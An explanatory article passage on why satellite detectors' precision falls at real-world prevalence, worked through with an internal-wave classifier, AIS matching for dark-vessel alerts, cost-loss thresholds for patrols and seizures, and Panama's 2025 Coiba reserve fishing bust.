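The network the service was running in June 2026 had 34,465 parameters, fewer than the one in that paper. When the classes were equal in size, its precision was 0.794 and its recall 0.964. Based on the experts' verdicts on its alerts, its precision was 0.192, meaning that about four out of five images the experts opened contained no internal waves.

Recall was almost the same in both cases, and the threshold was 0.5 in both. $F$, calculated from the balanced figures, is about 25%. With this value, the formula gives a precision of 0.17 at a prior of 5% and 0.192 at a prior of 5.8%.

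This close match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the team calculated what the precision would have been with equal classes from the images that experts had checked, rather than running a separate balanced test. Both figures therefore probably rest on many of the same images, and the difference between them is largely arithmetic. The difference still shows how misleading the balanced figure would have been for someone planning the experts' time.

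### A sealed test for the new model

The team then developed a replacement with about 131,000 parameters and tested it under stricter rules. In June the team froze the dataset and set aside 30,740 images, of which 1,537 (5%) showed internal waves. That is the estimated share in operational use, so precision on this set is measured at the rate expected in service.

The team did not look at the results on these images during development. It used other images to choose between designs and set the threshold, at 0.935. It wrote the scoring program in advance, then ran the finished model on the sealed set once. Developers who look at a test set repeatedly tend to keep the changes that happen to suit it, so the score rises even if the model is no better on new images.

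The team also split the data by location. Sentinel-1 returns to the same places on a regular cycle, and internal waves recur at certain sites, so two images taken weeks apart may be very similar. If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, a network could score well by recognising the place. Such a test would not show whether the network can find unknown sites, which is the aim of the service.

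On the sealed set, the model found 1,271 of the 1,537 images with waves and wrongly flagged 100 of the 29,203 without. Precision was 0.927, with a 95% interval of about 0.91 to 0.94 if the images are independent. With equal numbers of images with and without waves, precision at the same threshold was 0.996. F1 was 0.904 with this balanced mix and 0.874 with the sealed set's prior-matched mix, so the model met the team's interim F1 target of 0.90 only when the classes were balanced.

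### False alerts after ten days

Before the model had a record in service, the team tested it on 11,843 images that experts had judged in roughly the ten days after the freeze, keeping the threshold at 0.935. The false-positive rate rose from 0.34% to 1.0%, and precision at a prior of 5% fell from 0.927 to 0.810. At 4,000 images a day, that would mean about 38 false alerts daily instead of 13.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) fell only slightly, from 0.993 to 0.987. The team took this as evidence that the model still ranked images well and that only the threshold was out of date.

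But the area under the ROC curve is not very sensitive to this kind of problem. If an extra 0.66% of the images without waves score above the threshold, that alone can lower the area by at most 0.0066, even if they score above every image with waves. The number of false alerts still tripled. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, fell from 0.944 to 0.890, so the ranking had also become worse near the top.

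One ten-day window cannot show whether the decline was a trend. The check also provides little evidence about new locations, because only 736 of the images came from sites absent from the earlier data, and only 20 of those showed internal waves.

### What happened in service

The new model went into service on 22 July 2026. By 28 August, experts had checked 41,906 images and found internal waves in 7,812 of them. The team had promised in advance to publish the result.

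| Model and data | Share of images with waves | Precision | Recall | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, equal classes | 50% | 0.794 | 0.964 | 0.961 |
| Old model, in service | about 6% (calculated) | 0.192 | 0.963 | not reported |
| New model, equal classes | 50% | 0.996 | 0.827 | not reported |
| New model, sealed set | 5% | 0.927 | 0.827 | 0.993 |
| New model, ten days later | 5% | 0.810 | not reported | 0.987 |
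| New model, in service | 19% of checked images | 0.7936 | 0.669 | 0.933 |

The new model is a large improvement for the people who check its alerts. About four in five alerts were correct, compared with one in five from the old model, although the new model missed a third of the internal waves that the experts found. The prior-matched score was still too high, by much more than chance could explain.

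The gap is also larger than the fall in precision from 0.927 to 0.7936 suggests. Internal waves were nearly four times as common among the checked images as in the sealed set, which should have raised precision. With the error rates from the sealed test and a prior of 19%, the formula gives a precision of 0.98.

In service, the model wrongly flagged about 1,360 of 34,094 images without waves, as calculated from the service figures. This false-positive rate of 4.0% is almost twelve times the rate in the sealed test. If it applied to the whole stream and 5% of images contained waves, precision would be only about 0.47.

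That is probably too pessimistic. The review queue favours images with high scores, so the images without waves in it are likely to be harder than average, and the model would make fewer mistakes on the rest. This selection also affects the area under the ROC curve, which falls when images without waves are harder to tell from the others, even if the model has not changed. It is therefore hard to say how much of the fall from 0.993 to 0.933 comes from the model rather than the choice of images. The team acknowledges that its figures measured the review queue as well as the model.

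The gap may also come from how the sealed images were chosen. They were drawn from images that earlier classifiers had selected for expert review. A new network makes some new kinds of mistake, and an image that only the new network misclassifies would have been unlikely to enter the sealed set. The team did not test this explanation.

Of the 2,587 wave images that the model missed, all but seven had scores between 0.01 and the threshold of 0.935. The team concludes that these were doubtful cases rather than confident rejections. But that range covers nearly every possible score, and waves that the model confidently rejected would rarely have come up for review.

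### A banded look-alike

Some of the false alerts came from a few places where the sea surface has regular light and dark bands that look much like the crests of internal waves. The team suspects that sea ice or wind causes the bands. It shows sixteen images of the pattern from four places, two on the Antarctic coast, one in the South Atlantic and one in the North Pacific. Experts had rejected all sixteen, but the network scored some of them close to 1.

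The bands reappear when the satellite passes over again, so a single site can produce the same false alert repeatedly. Dividing the images at random would have put bands from the same site in both the training and the test data. The network could then have learned to reject those places without learning to recognise such bands elsewhere.

A small change to the network helped. Its filters produce a grid of responses, which the network has to reduce to one number per filter before it can decide. The earlier design took the average. The new one takes a generalised mean:

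$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{q}\right)^{1/q}$$

With $q = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and a larger $q$ gives more weight to the strongest responses. If a filter's responses in the four quarters of an image are 1, 1, 1 and 1 for one image and 4, 0, 0 and 0 for another, both average 1. With $q = 5$, the first image still gets 1 but the second gets about 3, so the network can distinguish a weak pattern all over the image from a strong one in a single place. The exponent the network learned averaged 4.9.

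Of 40 images that had repeatedly caused false alerts, the average number flagged per training run fell from 35.8 to 21.2. The 12 images that remained a problem showed the same kind of bands.

### Why recalibration does not help

When positive cases are rarer in service than in training, an obvious response is to correct the model's scores. If the model was trained on equal classes and only 5% of cases in service are positive, the correction divides the odds behind each score by 19. A score of 0.95 becomes 0.50, which is a better estimate of the probability that the alert is right.

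The correction keeps the images in the same order, however. Five illustrative images show what follows:

| Image | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal waves | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Internal waves | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Look-alike | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Internal waves | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Internal waves | 0.70 | 0.11 |

To find three of the four images with waves, the threshold must be below 0.93 on the original scale or below 0.41 on the corrected one. Either way, the look-alike also scores above the threshold, so precision is three in four. Any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores gives the same precision at a fixed recall, because the threshold must still fall just below the same image, with the same false alerts above it.

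A service that kept a threshold of 0.5 after the correction would flag only the two highest-scoring images. Precision would rise to 100%, but recall would fall from 100% to 50%. Raising the original threshold to 0.95 would have the same effect.

To raise precision without losing recall, the model has to rank the images better. The team compared its designs at a recall of 0.80 and a prior of 5%. More varied examples of sea without internal waves brought precision to 0.832. A network twice as wide reached 0.868, and the generalised mean brought it to 0.924. Widening the network further brought no clear gain, and neither did training on a mix closer to the operational prior.

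Recalibration is still useful for choosing a threshold and making scores mean what users think they mean. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) studied 30 medical imaging tasks and found that recalibrating to the new prior consistently gave the scores closest to the true outcomes. But the method needs an estimate of that prior, which the user may not have.

### How well the service knows its prior

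The 5% figure is itself uncertain because it comes from the images that experts have checked, and the classifier's scores determine which images those are. In its conclusions, the team no longer treats the operational prior as a known input to the test, but as a quantity the service is still estimating. It expects the estimate to improve as experts check images across the whole range of scores.

This uncertainty affects the headline result. At the sealed test's error rates, precision would be 0.83 if waves actually appeared in 2% of images, and 0.96 if they appeared in 10%.

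The review queue follows fixed rules, so some images have no chance of being reviewed, and weighting the results afterwards cannot correct for that. The team therefore recommends adding random selection before it measures performance again. If experts checked a randomly chosen one in every 50 low-scoring images, each of those could count as 50 when the team estimated the prior, the recall and the false-positive rate.

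The team that reported these results also built the classifier and runs the service, and one member did the expert checks. In the reply to the referee, Pinelo describes the follow-up study as a preprint under review. The team published a prediction that failed, which counts in its favour, but nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the measurements.

### From internal waves to ships

The arithmetic applies to ships as well, but a ship detector searches a continuous stretch of water, and there is no natural number of "non-ships" in it. It is easier to count false alerts per area. If a sea has $D$ ships and the detector raises $A$ false alerts in every 10,000 square kilometres, then

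$$\text{precision} = \frac{DR}{DR + A}$$

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and raises two false alerts per 10,000 square kilometres. Over an area of that size, its precision is 98% in a busy strait with 100 ships and 31% in a remote reserve with one. A single global precision figure would be misleading in both places. The false alert rate will also vary, because most false alerts depend on local conditions.

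Many ship datasets cannot supply $A$. *LS-SSDD-v1.0*, which introduces a set of Sentinel-1 images for training detectors of small ships, reports that every image in the earlier radar datasets contained at least one ship. A detector tested on those datasets is never run on an empty image. Leaving empty sea out of training may also cause more false alerts, because the detector has few examples from which to learn to reject it.

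*AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) comes closer to what a user needs because it estimates errors for whole scenes. It tests a detector that runs on the satellite to reduce the data sent to the ground. It measures misses and false alerts on small image tiles, then scales them up using the number of tiles and vessels in each scene. At a low threshold of 0.10, 25% of the detections were false. This is still an extrapolation, and it is valid only if the test tiles are typical of the scenes.

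The size of the drop in the internal-wave results does not carry over to ship detection, because ships have sharper outlines than waves and AIS can confirm some of them independently. Some remedies for recurring false alerts do not carry over either. Beukema and colleagues rely on maps of platforms and rocks, but there is no equivalent map for banded water, and blocking out the places where it recurs would hide any real internal waves there.

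Missed targets are less serious for the Internal Waves Service than for a coast guard. The service runs each new model over its whole archive, so it may find next year what it missed this year. It can therefore accept a high threshold and a recall of about 80%, although Pinelo and colleagues had earlier described missed waves as a permanent loss to the scientific record. A coast guard may also find a missed boat in the archive a year later, but by then it is too late to send a patrol.

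## How a detection becomes a suspected dark vessel

To find dark vessels, a service first matches detections to ships that broadcast on AIS, and treats any left unmatched as suspects. According to *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022), this is hard because ships rarely report at the exact moment of the image, and one AIS message can fit several ships in the image. Radar also shows moving ships in slightly the wrong place.

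### Where a ship could have been

AIS transmitters send a position every two seconds to three minutes, but many messages never reach a receiver. The simplest way to fill the gaps is interpolation. If a ship was at $x_1$ at time $t_1$ and at $x_2$ at time $t_2$, and kept a steady course and speed, its position at the image time $t$ was

$$x(t) = x_1 + \frac{t-t_1}{t_2-t_1}\,(x_2-x_1)$$

A ship that turned or stopped between the two messages was not at the position estimated from them, but its top speed limits how far away it could have been. For example, a boat might send two positions 10 nautical miles apart, one hour apart, with the satellite image taken half an hour after the first. If its top speed is 15 knots, the boat was within 7.5 nautical miles of both points when the image was taken. Circles of that radius around the two points overlap in a lens 5 nautical miles wide and 11 long.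 If the messages were four hours apart and the image was still taken midway, the lens would measure 50 by 59 nautical miles and could contain many other ships.

The boat is more likely to be in some parts of the lens than in others. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) used a year of AIS data, about 10 billion positions, to map where ships go. There is a map for each combination of six ship types, six speeds and 36 time intervals, or 1,296 maps in total. One shows where tugs travelling at 10 knots were ten minutes later.

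For each ship, they take one map for the last message before the image, $p_a$, and one for the first message after it, $p_b$. The ship has to fit both, so they multiply the maps and rescale the result to add up to one:

$$p(x) = \frac{p_a(x)\,p_b(x)}{\int p_a(x')\,p_b(x')\,dx'}$$

If the nearest message is within ten minutes of the image, the method takes a weighted average of the two maps instead of multiplying them. The maps are then often almost identical, so multiplying them would count the same information twice and could reject good matches. This method far outperformed simple interpolation from speed and course.

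Some AIS signals come from beacons that longline crews attach to their lines so that they can find them again. Kroodsma and colleagues identified 521 beacons in the area of their Indian Ocean images and 390 in the Pacific, compared with 203 vessels in both areas together. They removed the beacons, which are too small to show up in the radar images. Software that treated a beacon as a ship could match its signal to a boat that was hauling in the line but not broadcasting AIS, and the boat would no longer be listed as a suspected dark vessel.

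### Why radar misplaces moving ships

A SAR system works out where a target lies along the satellite's track from the Doppler shift, the change in the frequency of its echoes as the satellite passes. The processing assumes that the target is standing still. A ship moving towards the radar adds to the shift and appears too far forward along the track, while a ship moving away appears too far back. The displacement is

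$$\Delta = R\,\frac{v_r}{V_{\text{sat}}}$$

where $R$ is the slant range (the straight-line distance from satellite to ship), $v_r$ is the ship's speed along that line, and $V_{\text{sat}}$ is the satellite's speed.

Consider a ship sailing at 15 knots, or 7.7 metres per second, directly away from the satellite's track near the far edge of a Sentinel-1 image. The beam there arrives at about 46 degrees from the vertical, so the ship's speed along it is 7.7 × sin 46°, or about 5.5 metres per second. With a slant range of about 950 kilometres and a satellite speed of 7.5 kilometres per second,

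$$\Delta = 950{,}000 \times \frac{5.5}{7{,}500} \approx 700\ \text{metres}$$

That is 70 pixels. A ship sailing parallel to the track would not shift, and two ships passing each other on opposite courses across the track could each shift 700 metres, in opposite directions.

AIS messages include speed and course, so software can calculate the displacement and move each AIS position to where the ship should appear in the image. It cannot do this for a ship that isn't transmitting AIS. Unless a visible wake shows the true position, the reported position of a dark vessel can be off by several hundred metres, which could put a vessel near the boundary of a reserve on the wrong side of it.

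### Scoring the candidates

The next step is to score how well each detection fits each ship. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Ship Detection via Optical and SAR Collaboration*, compare position, length, width and course:

$$s = \sum_f \lambda_f\, e^{-d_f^2/\mu_f^2}$$

Here $d_f$ is the difference between image and AIS in feature $f$, $\mu_f$ is the tolerance for that difference, and the weights $\lambda_f$ add up to one. Position has a weight of 0.5, length and course 0.2 each, and width 0.1, because radar tends to exaggerate the width of ships. The tolerance for position is 500 metres. An uncorrected displacement of 700 metres would reduce the position term from 0.5 to 0.07, so an otherwise perfect pair would score 0.57 instead of 1. Li and colleagues mention the displacement as a source of error but don't describe a correction for it.

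A service also has to decide how low a score it will accept. Kroodsma and colleagues compare the chance that a detection is the broadcasting ship with the chance that it is something else. They accept the match if

$$p_v\,p_d > d_d\,p_d + p_f$$

where $p_v$ is the probability per square kilometre that the ship was at that spot, $p_d$ the chance that the radar would detect it, $d_d$ the number of silent ships per square kilometre, and $p_f$ the number of false detections per square kilometre. The more silent ships and false detections there are in an area, the better a match has to be.

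They settled on a minimum $p_v$ of 0.000025 per square kilometre, the value for a ship equally likely to be anywhere in an area of 40,000 square kilometres. Such a low threshold suits the open ocean, where a detection usually has few possible explanations, but it would produce many wrong matches in a crowded strait.

### Assigning detections to ships

A detection can belong to only one ship, so the software has to choose among overlapping pairs. These illustrative scores show how the choice can create a dark vessel:

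| | Detection 1 | Detection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ship A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Ship B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A greedy method takes the best pair first, A with detection 1. That leaves B with detection 2, and their score of 0.1 is too low for a match, so detection 2 becomes a suspected dark vessel. A global method maximizes the total score. It pairs A with detection 2 and B with detection 1, for a total of 1.6 instead of 1.0, and neither detection becomes a suspected dark vessel.

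The global method can still be wrong. If the radar missed ship B and detection 2 was a silent ship, the method would give both detections the wrong name and hide the silent ship. Li and colleagues use a global method, while Kroodsma and colleagues use a greedy one and check ambiguous matches by hand. Only nine of Kroodsma and colleagues' likely matches, about 2%, were ambiguous, but they studied the open ocean, where ships are usually far apart.

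Starboard, the platform whose guide Lehmann wrote, shows the result to users as coloured boxes. It has scored matches from 0 to 1 since May 2025, taking account of the uncertainty in both the AIS position and the satellite's own positioning:

| Match score | Box | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | white | AIS match |
| 0.5 or less | yellow | possible dark vessel |
| No score | red | likely dark vessel |

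If several ships have very similar scores, Starboard lists all their names and leaves the choice to the analyst. Picking one would hide the uncertainty, particularly near ports and anchorages, where such close scores are most common.

The labels are easy to misread because the colours describe only the AIS match. If the detector mistakes a rock for a vessel and no ship is broadcasting nearby, the rock has no score and gets a red box labelled "likely dark vessel". A yellow box may mark an ordinary ship whose last AIS message was hours old. Lehmann gives no figures for how often boxes of each colour turn out to be silent ships.

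### A test in the Bohai Strait

Li and colleagues tested their method on two optical images and two radar images of the Bohai Strait, a busy passage in northern China. They used AIS data from an hour around each pass. Before matching, they corrected the detector's output by hand:

| | Optical, March 2024, late morning | Radar, October 2024, early morning |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 142 | 208 |
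| False alarms removed | 26 | 30 |
| Missed ships added | 10 | 86 |
| Ships used for matching | 126 | 264 |
| Ships matched to AIS | 121 (96.03%) | 196 (74.24%) |
| Ships left unmatched | 5 | 68 |
| AIS ships left unmatched | 40 of 161 | 268 of 464 |

The percentages are association rates, the share of ships that were matched, correctly or not. Of the matches, 91.74% were correct in the optical images and 91.33% in the radar images, which leaves 10 wrong pairs in the optical images and 17 in the radar images. Li and colleagues do not explain how they determined which pairs were correct.

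A method can have a higher association rate because it makes more wrong matches. One competing method matched 76.14% of the radar ships, five more ships than the paper's own method, but its lower accuracy implies only one more correct pair (180 compared with 179).

Of the 68 unmatched radar ships, 50 were less than 50 metres long, and Li and colleagues classify 48 as fishing boats. They inferred the type from the ratio of length to width, which is weak evidence when radar exaggerates width. Still, it is plausible that many were small fishing boats, because such boats often have no AIS or fail to report. The optical images were taken in daylight, when cargo ships dominated the traffic, so the night fishing fleet probably contributed as much as the sensor to the lower association rate on radar.

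### Where the false alarms end up

The results would have looked much worse if the false alarms had been included. A false alarm is a detection with no ship, so it normally has no AIS match. If none of the 26 optical false alarms had matched by chance, the unmatched list would have contained those 26 and at most 5 ships, so at least 84% of it would have been false. For radar, at least 31% would have been false.

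An illustrative example shows why a good detector can produce a poor list of suspects. Of 1,000 detections, 950 are ships and 50 are false alarms, so precision is 95%. Of the ships, 900 broadcast and 50 are dark in the strict sense that they send no signal. The matching software fails to match 45 of the broadcasting ships:

| | Detections | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting ships | 900 | 855 | 45 |
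| Dark vessels | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| False alarms | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 855 | 145 |

Only 50 of the 145 unmatched detections, or 34%, are dark vessels. False alarms make up 5% of all detections but another 34% of the unmatched ones, because matching removes most of the real ships and none of the false alarms. Even a detector with no false alarms would bring the share of dark vessels to only 53%, since the 45 failed matches would remain. (The table assumes that no dark vessel or false alarm matches another ship's signal by chance.)

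The share of unmatched detections that are dark vessels depends heavily on how many ships are dark. If only 10 of the 950 ships were dark and the error rates stayed the same, the share would be about 9%.

False alarms matter less where many ships do not broadcast AIS. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at most about 2% of its worldwide radar detections were false. Nearly half of the vessels had no AIS match, so even if every false detection went unmatched, false detections would make up only about 4% of the unmatched group. A fisheries officer cannot rely on that figure in waters where almost every vessel broadcasts, because few real vessels there go unmatched and false detections can make up a larger share of the group.

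The list also leaves out silent vessels that the radar missed. Kroodsma and colleagues found 88 unmatched vessels in their Indian Ocean images. The radar detected over 90% of 60-metre vessels but only about 20% of 20-metre ones. After correcting for this, they estimated that 172 silent vessels were present, give or take 30. The correction assumes that silent vessels reflect radar as well as broadcasting vessels of the same length, which may not be true if more of the silent ones are wooden.

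### Why a real ship may have no match

Many ships can lawfully sail without broadcasting AIS. The international AIS requirement covers passenger ships and larger cargo ships but exempts fishing vessels, and national rules vary. At the time of the longline study, South Korea required AIS on fishing vessels above 10 tons. Taiwan had no such rule until 2022, and Kroodsma and colleagues knew of none for the Seychelles. The Taiwanese and Seychellois fleets did about 90% of the fishing in the Indian Ocean study area and may account for all the vessels there that were not broadcasting. If so, those vessels may have broken no AIS rule.

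A fishing vessel that does not broadcast AIS may still report to the authorities through a private vessel monitoring system, but a service that receives only AIS cannot distinguish it from a boat that reports to nobody. Warships often do not broadcast AIS either, and a captain may switch it off where the signal could attract pirates.

Other ships broadcast, but the service does not receive their messages. Satellites have trouble separating overlapping signals in crowded waters, and some governments restrict the data from receivers on shore. Most of the unmatched non-fishing vessels in the worldwide study, such as cargo ships and tankers, were in parts of Asia with poor satellite reception. Paolo and colleagues therefore use the term "not publicly tracked", which does not imply that the crew did anything. Li and colleagues define dark ships as those that shut off their transmitters or consistently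 evade signal collection, but apply the name to every unmatched ship.

False AIS data can leave a broadcasting ship unmatched or match a ship to the wrong identity. A ship that broadcasts a false position appears as an unmatched detection where it really is, and as an AIS signal with no ship where it claims to be. A ship that broadcasts its true position under another ship's identity may match perfectly, so a match doesn't confirm the ship's identity. A large difference between the AIS length and the length in the image can reveal a borrowed identity, but not if the two ships are about the same size. Interference with satellite navigation can also shift the positions that honest crews broadcast.

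If a small ship broadcasts an AIS position but does not appear in the image, that is only weak evidence that the position is false. The radar in the longline study missed about a quarter of the broadcasting vessels, nearly all of them under 60 metres long. It detected 42 of 46 larger vessels, so the absence of a 200-metre tanker would be stronger evidence, though still not conclusive.

### From an object to an illegal act

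An alert about a dark vessel can combine several claims that need different evidence. Sharma (2026), in *Dark VesselNet*, distinguishes a radar object, a possible vessel, a vessel without an AIS match, an alert that deserves review, and confirmed illegal activity. Applied to the silent longliner in the closed reserve, the distinction looks like this:

| Claim | What supports it | What could still be wrong |
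|---|---|---|
| There is an object | a bright spot in the image | it is a wave or a radar ghost |
| It is a vessel | its size, shape or wake | it is a rock or a new turbine |
| It is an unmatched vessel | no AIS track fits | its messages did not reach the service |
| It is suspicious | it should be broadcasting, or has no clear reason to be there | it is exempt, or only passing through |
| It is breaking the law | proof of what it did and which rules apply | a court or authority has to decide |

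A detector's precision is evidence only for the first two claims. The third also depends on the AIS data and the matching rules, and the fourth on facts that the image may not show. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) estimates two such facts, a ship's class and its gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume), to judge whether the ship should be broadcasting.

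Length estimates are rough for small ships. In the worldwide study, the typical error was about 22 metres across ships of all sizes. A service with that error could not reliably tell a 30-metre boat from a 50-metre one, although different AIS rules might apply to them.

The label "fishing vessel" also needs careful interpretation. The classifier in the worldwide study bases it on the ship's estimated length and maps of the surrounding area, including water depth, distance from port and normal traffic, rather than on the ship's appearance. It was right about 90% of the time on ships whose type was known from AIS, which makes it useful for mapping fleets. But if it labels a ship as a fishing vessel largely because the ship is on a fishing ground, the label adds little evidence about what that ship was doing.

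Paolo and colleagues also found an average of more than 20 untracked fishing vessels a week in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. The park allows fishing in many of its zones, so an inspector would need to know a vessel's zone and permit to judge whether it was fishing legally. Even in a closed zone, one radar image cannot show whether a longliner had its lines in the water or was passing through.

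## What users decide on the strength of an alert

A duty officer who sees an unmatched detection can ignore it, order a sharper image, send an aircraft, or send a boat with a boarding party. An unnecessary image wastes a little money, but seizing an innocent ship can cost its owner a great deal, so an alert must be much more reliable to justify a seizure than to justify ordering an image.

### Weighing the cost against the loss

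Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such choices. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives it for a user who can either pay a cost $C$ to protect against an event or do nothing and suffer a loss $L$ if the event occurs. If the probability of the event is $p$, protection costs $C$ either way, and doing nothing costs $pL$ on average. The user should therefore act when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

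The ratio is often low. Richardson quotes 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, so a road authority should send out its lorries whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight. On nights when the chance is only just above that, about seven trips in eight are unnecessary, but the authority still does better by sending the lorries than by not gritting.

At sea the rule needs two changes. An aircraft may arrive too late, so if it reaches a real target in time with probability $r$, the threshold rises to $C/(rL)$. Acting on a false alert can also harm somebody other than the user. If $H$ is the harm to an innocent ship, the expected benefit $pL$ has to exceed $C + (1-p)H$, which gives

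$$p > \frac{C+H}{L+H}$$

The rule also assumes that the user can put a number on each loss and cares only about the average loss over many decisions. Both assumptions are hard to accept when a wrong decision could mean that a crew drowns.

### Four decisions about one alert

In the earlier example of unmatched detections, 34% were really dark vessels. The costs in this table are illustrative, in euros:

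| Decision | Cost of acting | Loss avoided if the alert is true | Harm if it is false | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request another image | 500 | depends on the flight that follows | 0 | 4% |
| Send a patrol aircraft | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 20% |
| Launch a rescue | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 0 | 1% |
| Board and seize the ship | 60,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |

With these numbers, a 34% chance is high enough to justify the image and the aircraft but far too low to justify a seizure. Without the harm column, the threshold for a seizure would be 60,000 divided by 200,000, or 30%. An authority that counted only its own fuel and crew hours would therefore seize ships from a list on which two entries in three were wrong.

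An image stops no fishing by itself, so its value comes from the flights it saves. Suppose the second image confirms 90% of the real dark vessels and wrongly confirms 10% of everything else, and the aircraft flies only after a confirmation. For 100 alerts, the two policies compare as follows:

| | Fly to every alert | Order an image first |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on images | 0 | 50,000 |
| Flights | 100 | about 37 |
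| Dark vessels reached | 34 | about 31 |
| Loss avoided, minus all costs | 700,000 | about 1,110,000 |

The image policy misses three real vessels but avoids 63 flights. On the same assumptions, an image is worth ordering when the chance that the alert is true is between about 4% and about 65%. Above that range, it is better to send the aircraft at once, because an image would prevent few wasted flights.

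Delay can reverse this. If half the confirmed vessels have left by the time the aircraft arrives, the image policy yields only about 340,000, less than half the return from flying immediately. If the alert is old, the flight itself may not be worthwhile. When only half the real vessels are still within reach, the aircraft's threshold doubles to 40%, so a 34% alert no longer justifies sending it.

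The probability also has to be for the right event. The 1% threshold for a rescue applies to the chance that people are in danger, rather than the chance that a boat is not broadcasting. If one silent boat in a thousand were in distress, the 34% alert would mean a 0.034% chance of an emergency. But if a family had reported a yacht overdue and the detection lay on its planned route, the chance might well exceed 1%, even though the bright spot was probably a wave.

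Deciding whether to seize a vessel raises the same difficulty. If half the dark vessels in a closed reserve were fishing there and the rest were passing through, the chance of an offence would be 17% rather than 34%.

The officer also cannot read $p$ off the screen, because a detector's score need not match the share of alerts that turn out to be right. Richardson's remedy for unreliable forecast probabilities is to relabel them from past results, so that users can take them at face value. A service could relabel its detector's scores in the same way, using alerts whose outcomes it knows. Each new score would be an average over past alerts, so the officer would still have to adjust it for what she can see in each case, such as a clear wake or a reef at the same spot on the chart.

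### One service, several thresholds

A service that sends everyone the alerts above one fixed score has settled the balance between false alerts and misses for all its users, whatever their costs. The illustration at the start had 1,000 bright objects, of which 100 were ships, and a detector that found 90 of the ships and raised 30 false alerts. Assume now that each ship is one the user wants to reach. The table gives the total expense to two users, in units of the cost of one response:

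| User | Loss from a missed ship | Never respond | Respond to every object | Respond to alerts | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft patrol | 5 | 500 | 1,000 | 170 | 100 |
| Rescue service | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,120 | 100 |

Richardson measures a forecast's value as the share of the possible saving it delivers, with savings counted from the cheaper of always acting and never acting. The patrol saves 330 of a possible 400, or about 83%. For the rescue service the value is negative, because missing ten ships costs it more than making 880 extra trips would. A rescue service should receive the low-scoring alerts that a fisheries patrol would not want, although it cannot visit every bright spot in the sea.

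Richardson found the same pattern in real yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. When the centre supplied probabilities instead and users chose their own thresholds, a much wider range of users benefited.

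The people who set the threshold often don't bear the consequences of the errors. In fisheries work, a false alert wastes patrol money, while a miss depletes fish stocks and reduces the income of crews who obey the rules. The wasted money is easier to see than the harm from a miss. Lehmann observes that analysts will rarely justify an expensive response to a detection that may be false, which helps explain why Ai2's users asked for precision. This reluctance also means that poachers who show up only as weak detections are less likely to be pursued.

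A false rescue alert wastes crew hours, exposes the rescuers to some danger and leaves them farther from the next call. But a miss harms people in the water, who had no say in setting the alert threshold.

A slick disperses, so pollution control authorities may lose the evidence if they wait for a second image. Most checks of CleanSeaNet alerts find nothing. But if a 20% chance of finding pollution is enough to justify a flight, sending aircraft could still be the right policy even when four flights in five find nothing.

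In sanctions work, shipowners bear much of the cost of an error, and a listing can be expensive even if nobody boards the ship. The EU listed three gas carriers connected with the Japanese company MOL in May 2025 and removed them in July, according to gCaptain's *EU Delists Three Sanctioned MOL LNG Carriers* (2025). The ships were little used in between, and one on its way to the Arctic turned round near the Canary Islands. No detector was at fault, and the EU removed the ships after assurances that they would not carry Russian Arctic gas, but the case gives some idea of what a mistaken listing would cost.

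Forecasting research has also addressed this split between issuer and user. In *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) built a rainfall warning system for the English county of Devon from explicit tables of losses, one for the forecaster and one for a typical member of the public. They fitted it on one winter and tested it on the next. The UK Met Office's own tool, which does not use explicit losses, issued fewer high-level warnings than the version based on the public's losses, so it may not suit people who are averse to risk.

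Economou and colleagues consider the loss table the hardest and most important part of a warning system. They argue that an agency is "on shaky ground" if it cannot state its losses and submit them to outside scrutiny. Whenever a coast guard chooses a threshold, it accepts some number of wasted flights to save one crew. It might find writing that number down distasteful, but doing so lets others object to it.

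### Panama, January 2025

The operation in Panama's Cordillera de Coiba reserve is a useful test of all this because its outcome is partly public. Longlining is illegal throughout the reserve, which covers about 67,900 square kilometres of the Pacific. According to the sponsored Grist article, vessel tracking and satellite analysis found fourteen longliners operating there "over three months", which led to the largest illegal-fishing seizure in the country's protected waters. The operation did take place, but sources differ considerably on the details.

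A week after the seizure, the environment ministry, MiAmbiente, reported in *El Comité de Gobernanza del Área Protegida Cordillera de Coiba* (2025) that 16 longliners had been detected and six faced sanction proceedings. WildAid, a conservation group that works with the ministry, reported that the authorities had seized all 16. The fullest account, Mongabay's *What happened to the vessels Panama busted in 2025 for fishing* (2026), relies on government files that a local nonprofit obtained through freedom of information requests. The files list 21 vessels, seven of which the authorities seized. The head of Panama's fisheries regulator said the longest stay in the reserve was six days, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of three months.

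Global Fishing Watch's *From Detection to Deterrence* describes its analysis of tracking data for fourteen suspicious vessels. That figure is probably the 21 vessels minus the seven seized ones, since the files show that the fisheries regulator, ARAP, later fined fourteen unseized vessels.

According to Mongabay's *Panama conducts large illegal fishing bust in protected Pacific waters* (2025), the authorities detected the first entry on 10 January. They did not send boats after this first alert, but followed the vessels from the air and by satellite over the next ten days. ARAP's monitoring centre warned the captains to leave, but they stayed, perhaps because earlier warnings had never led to anything.

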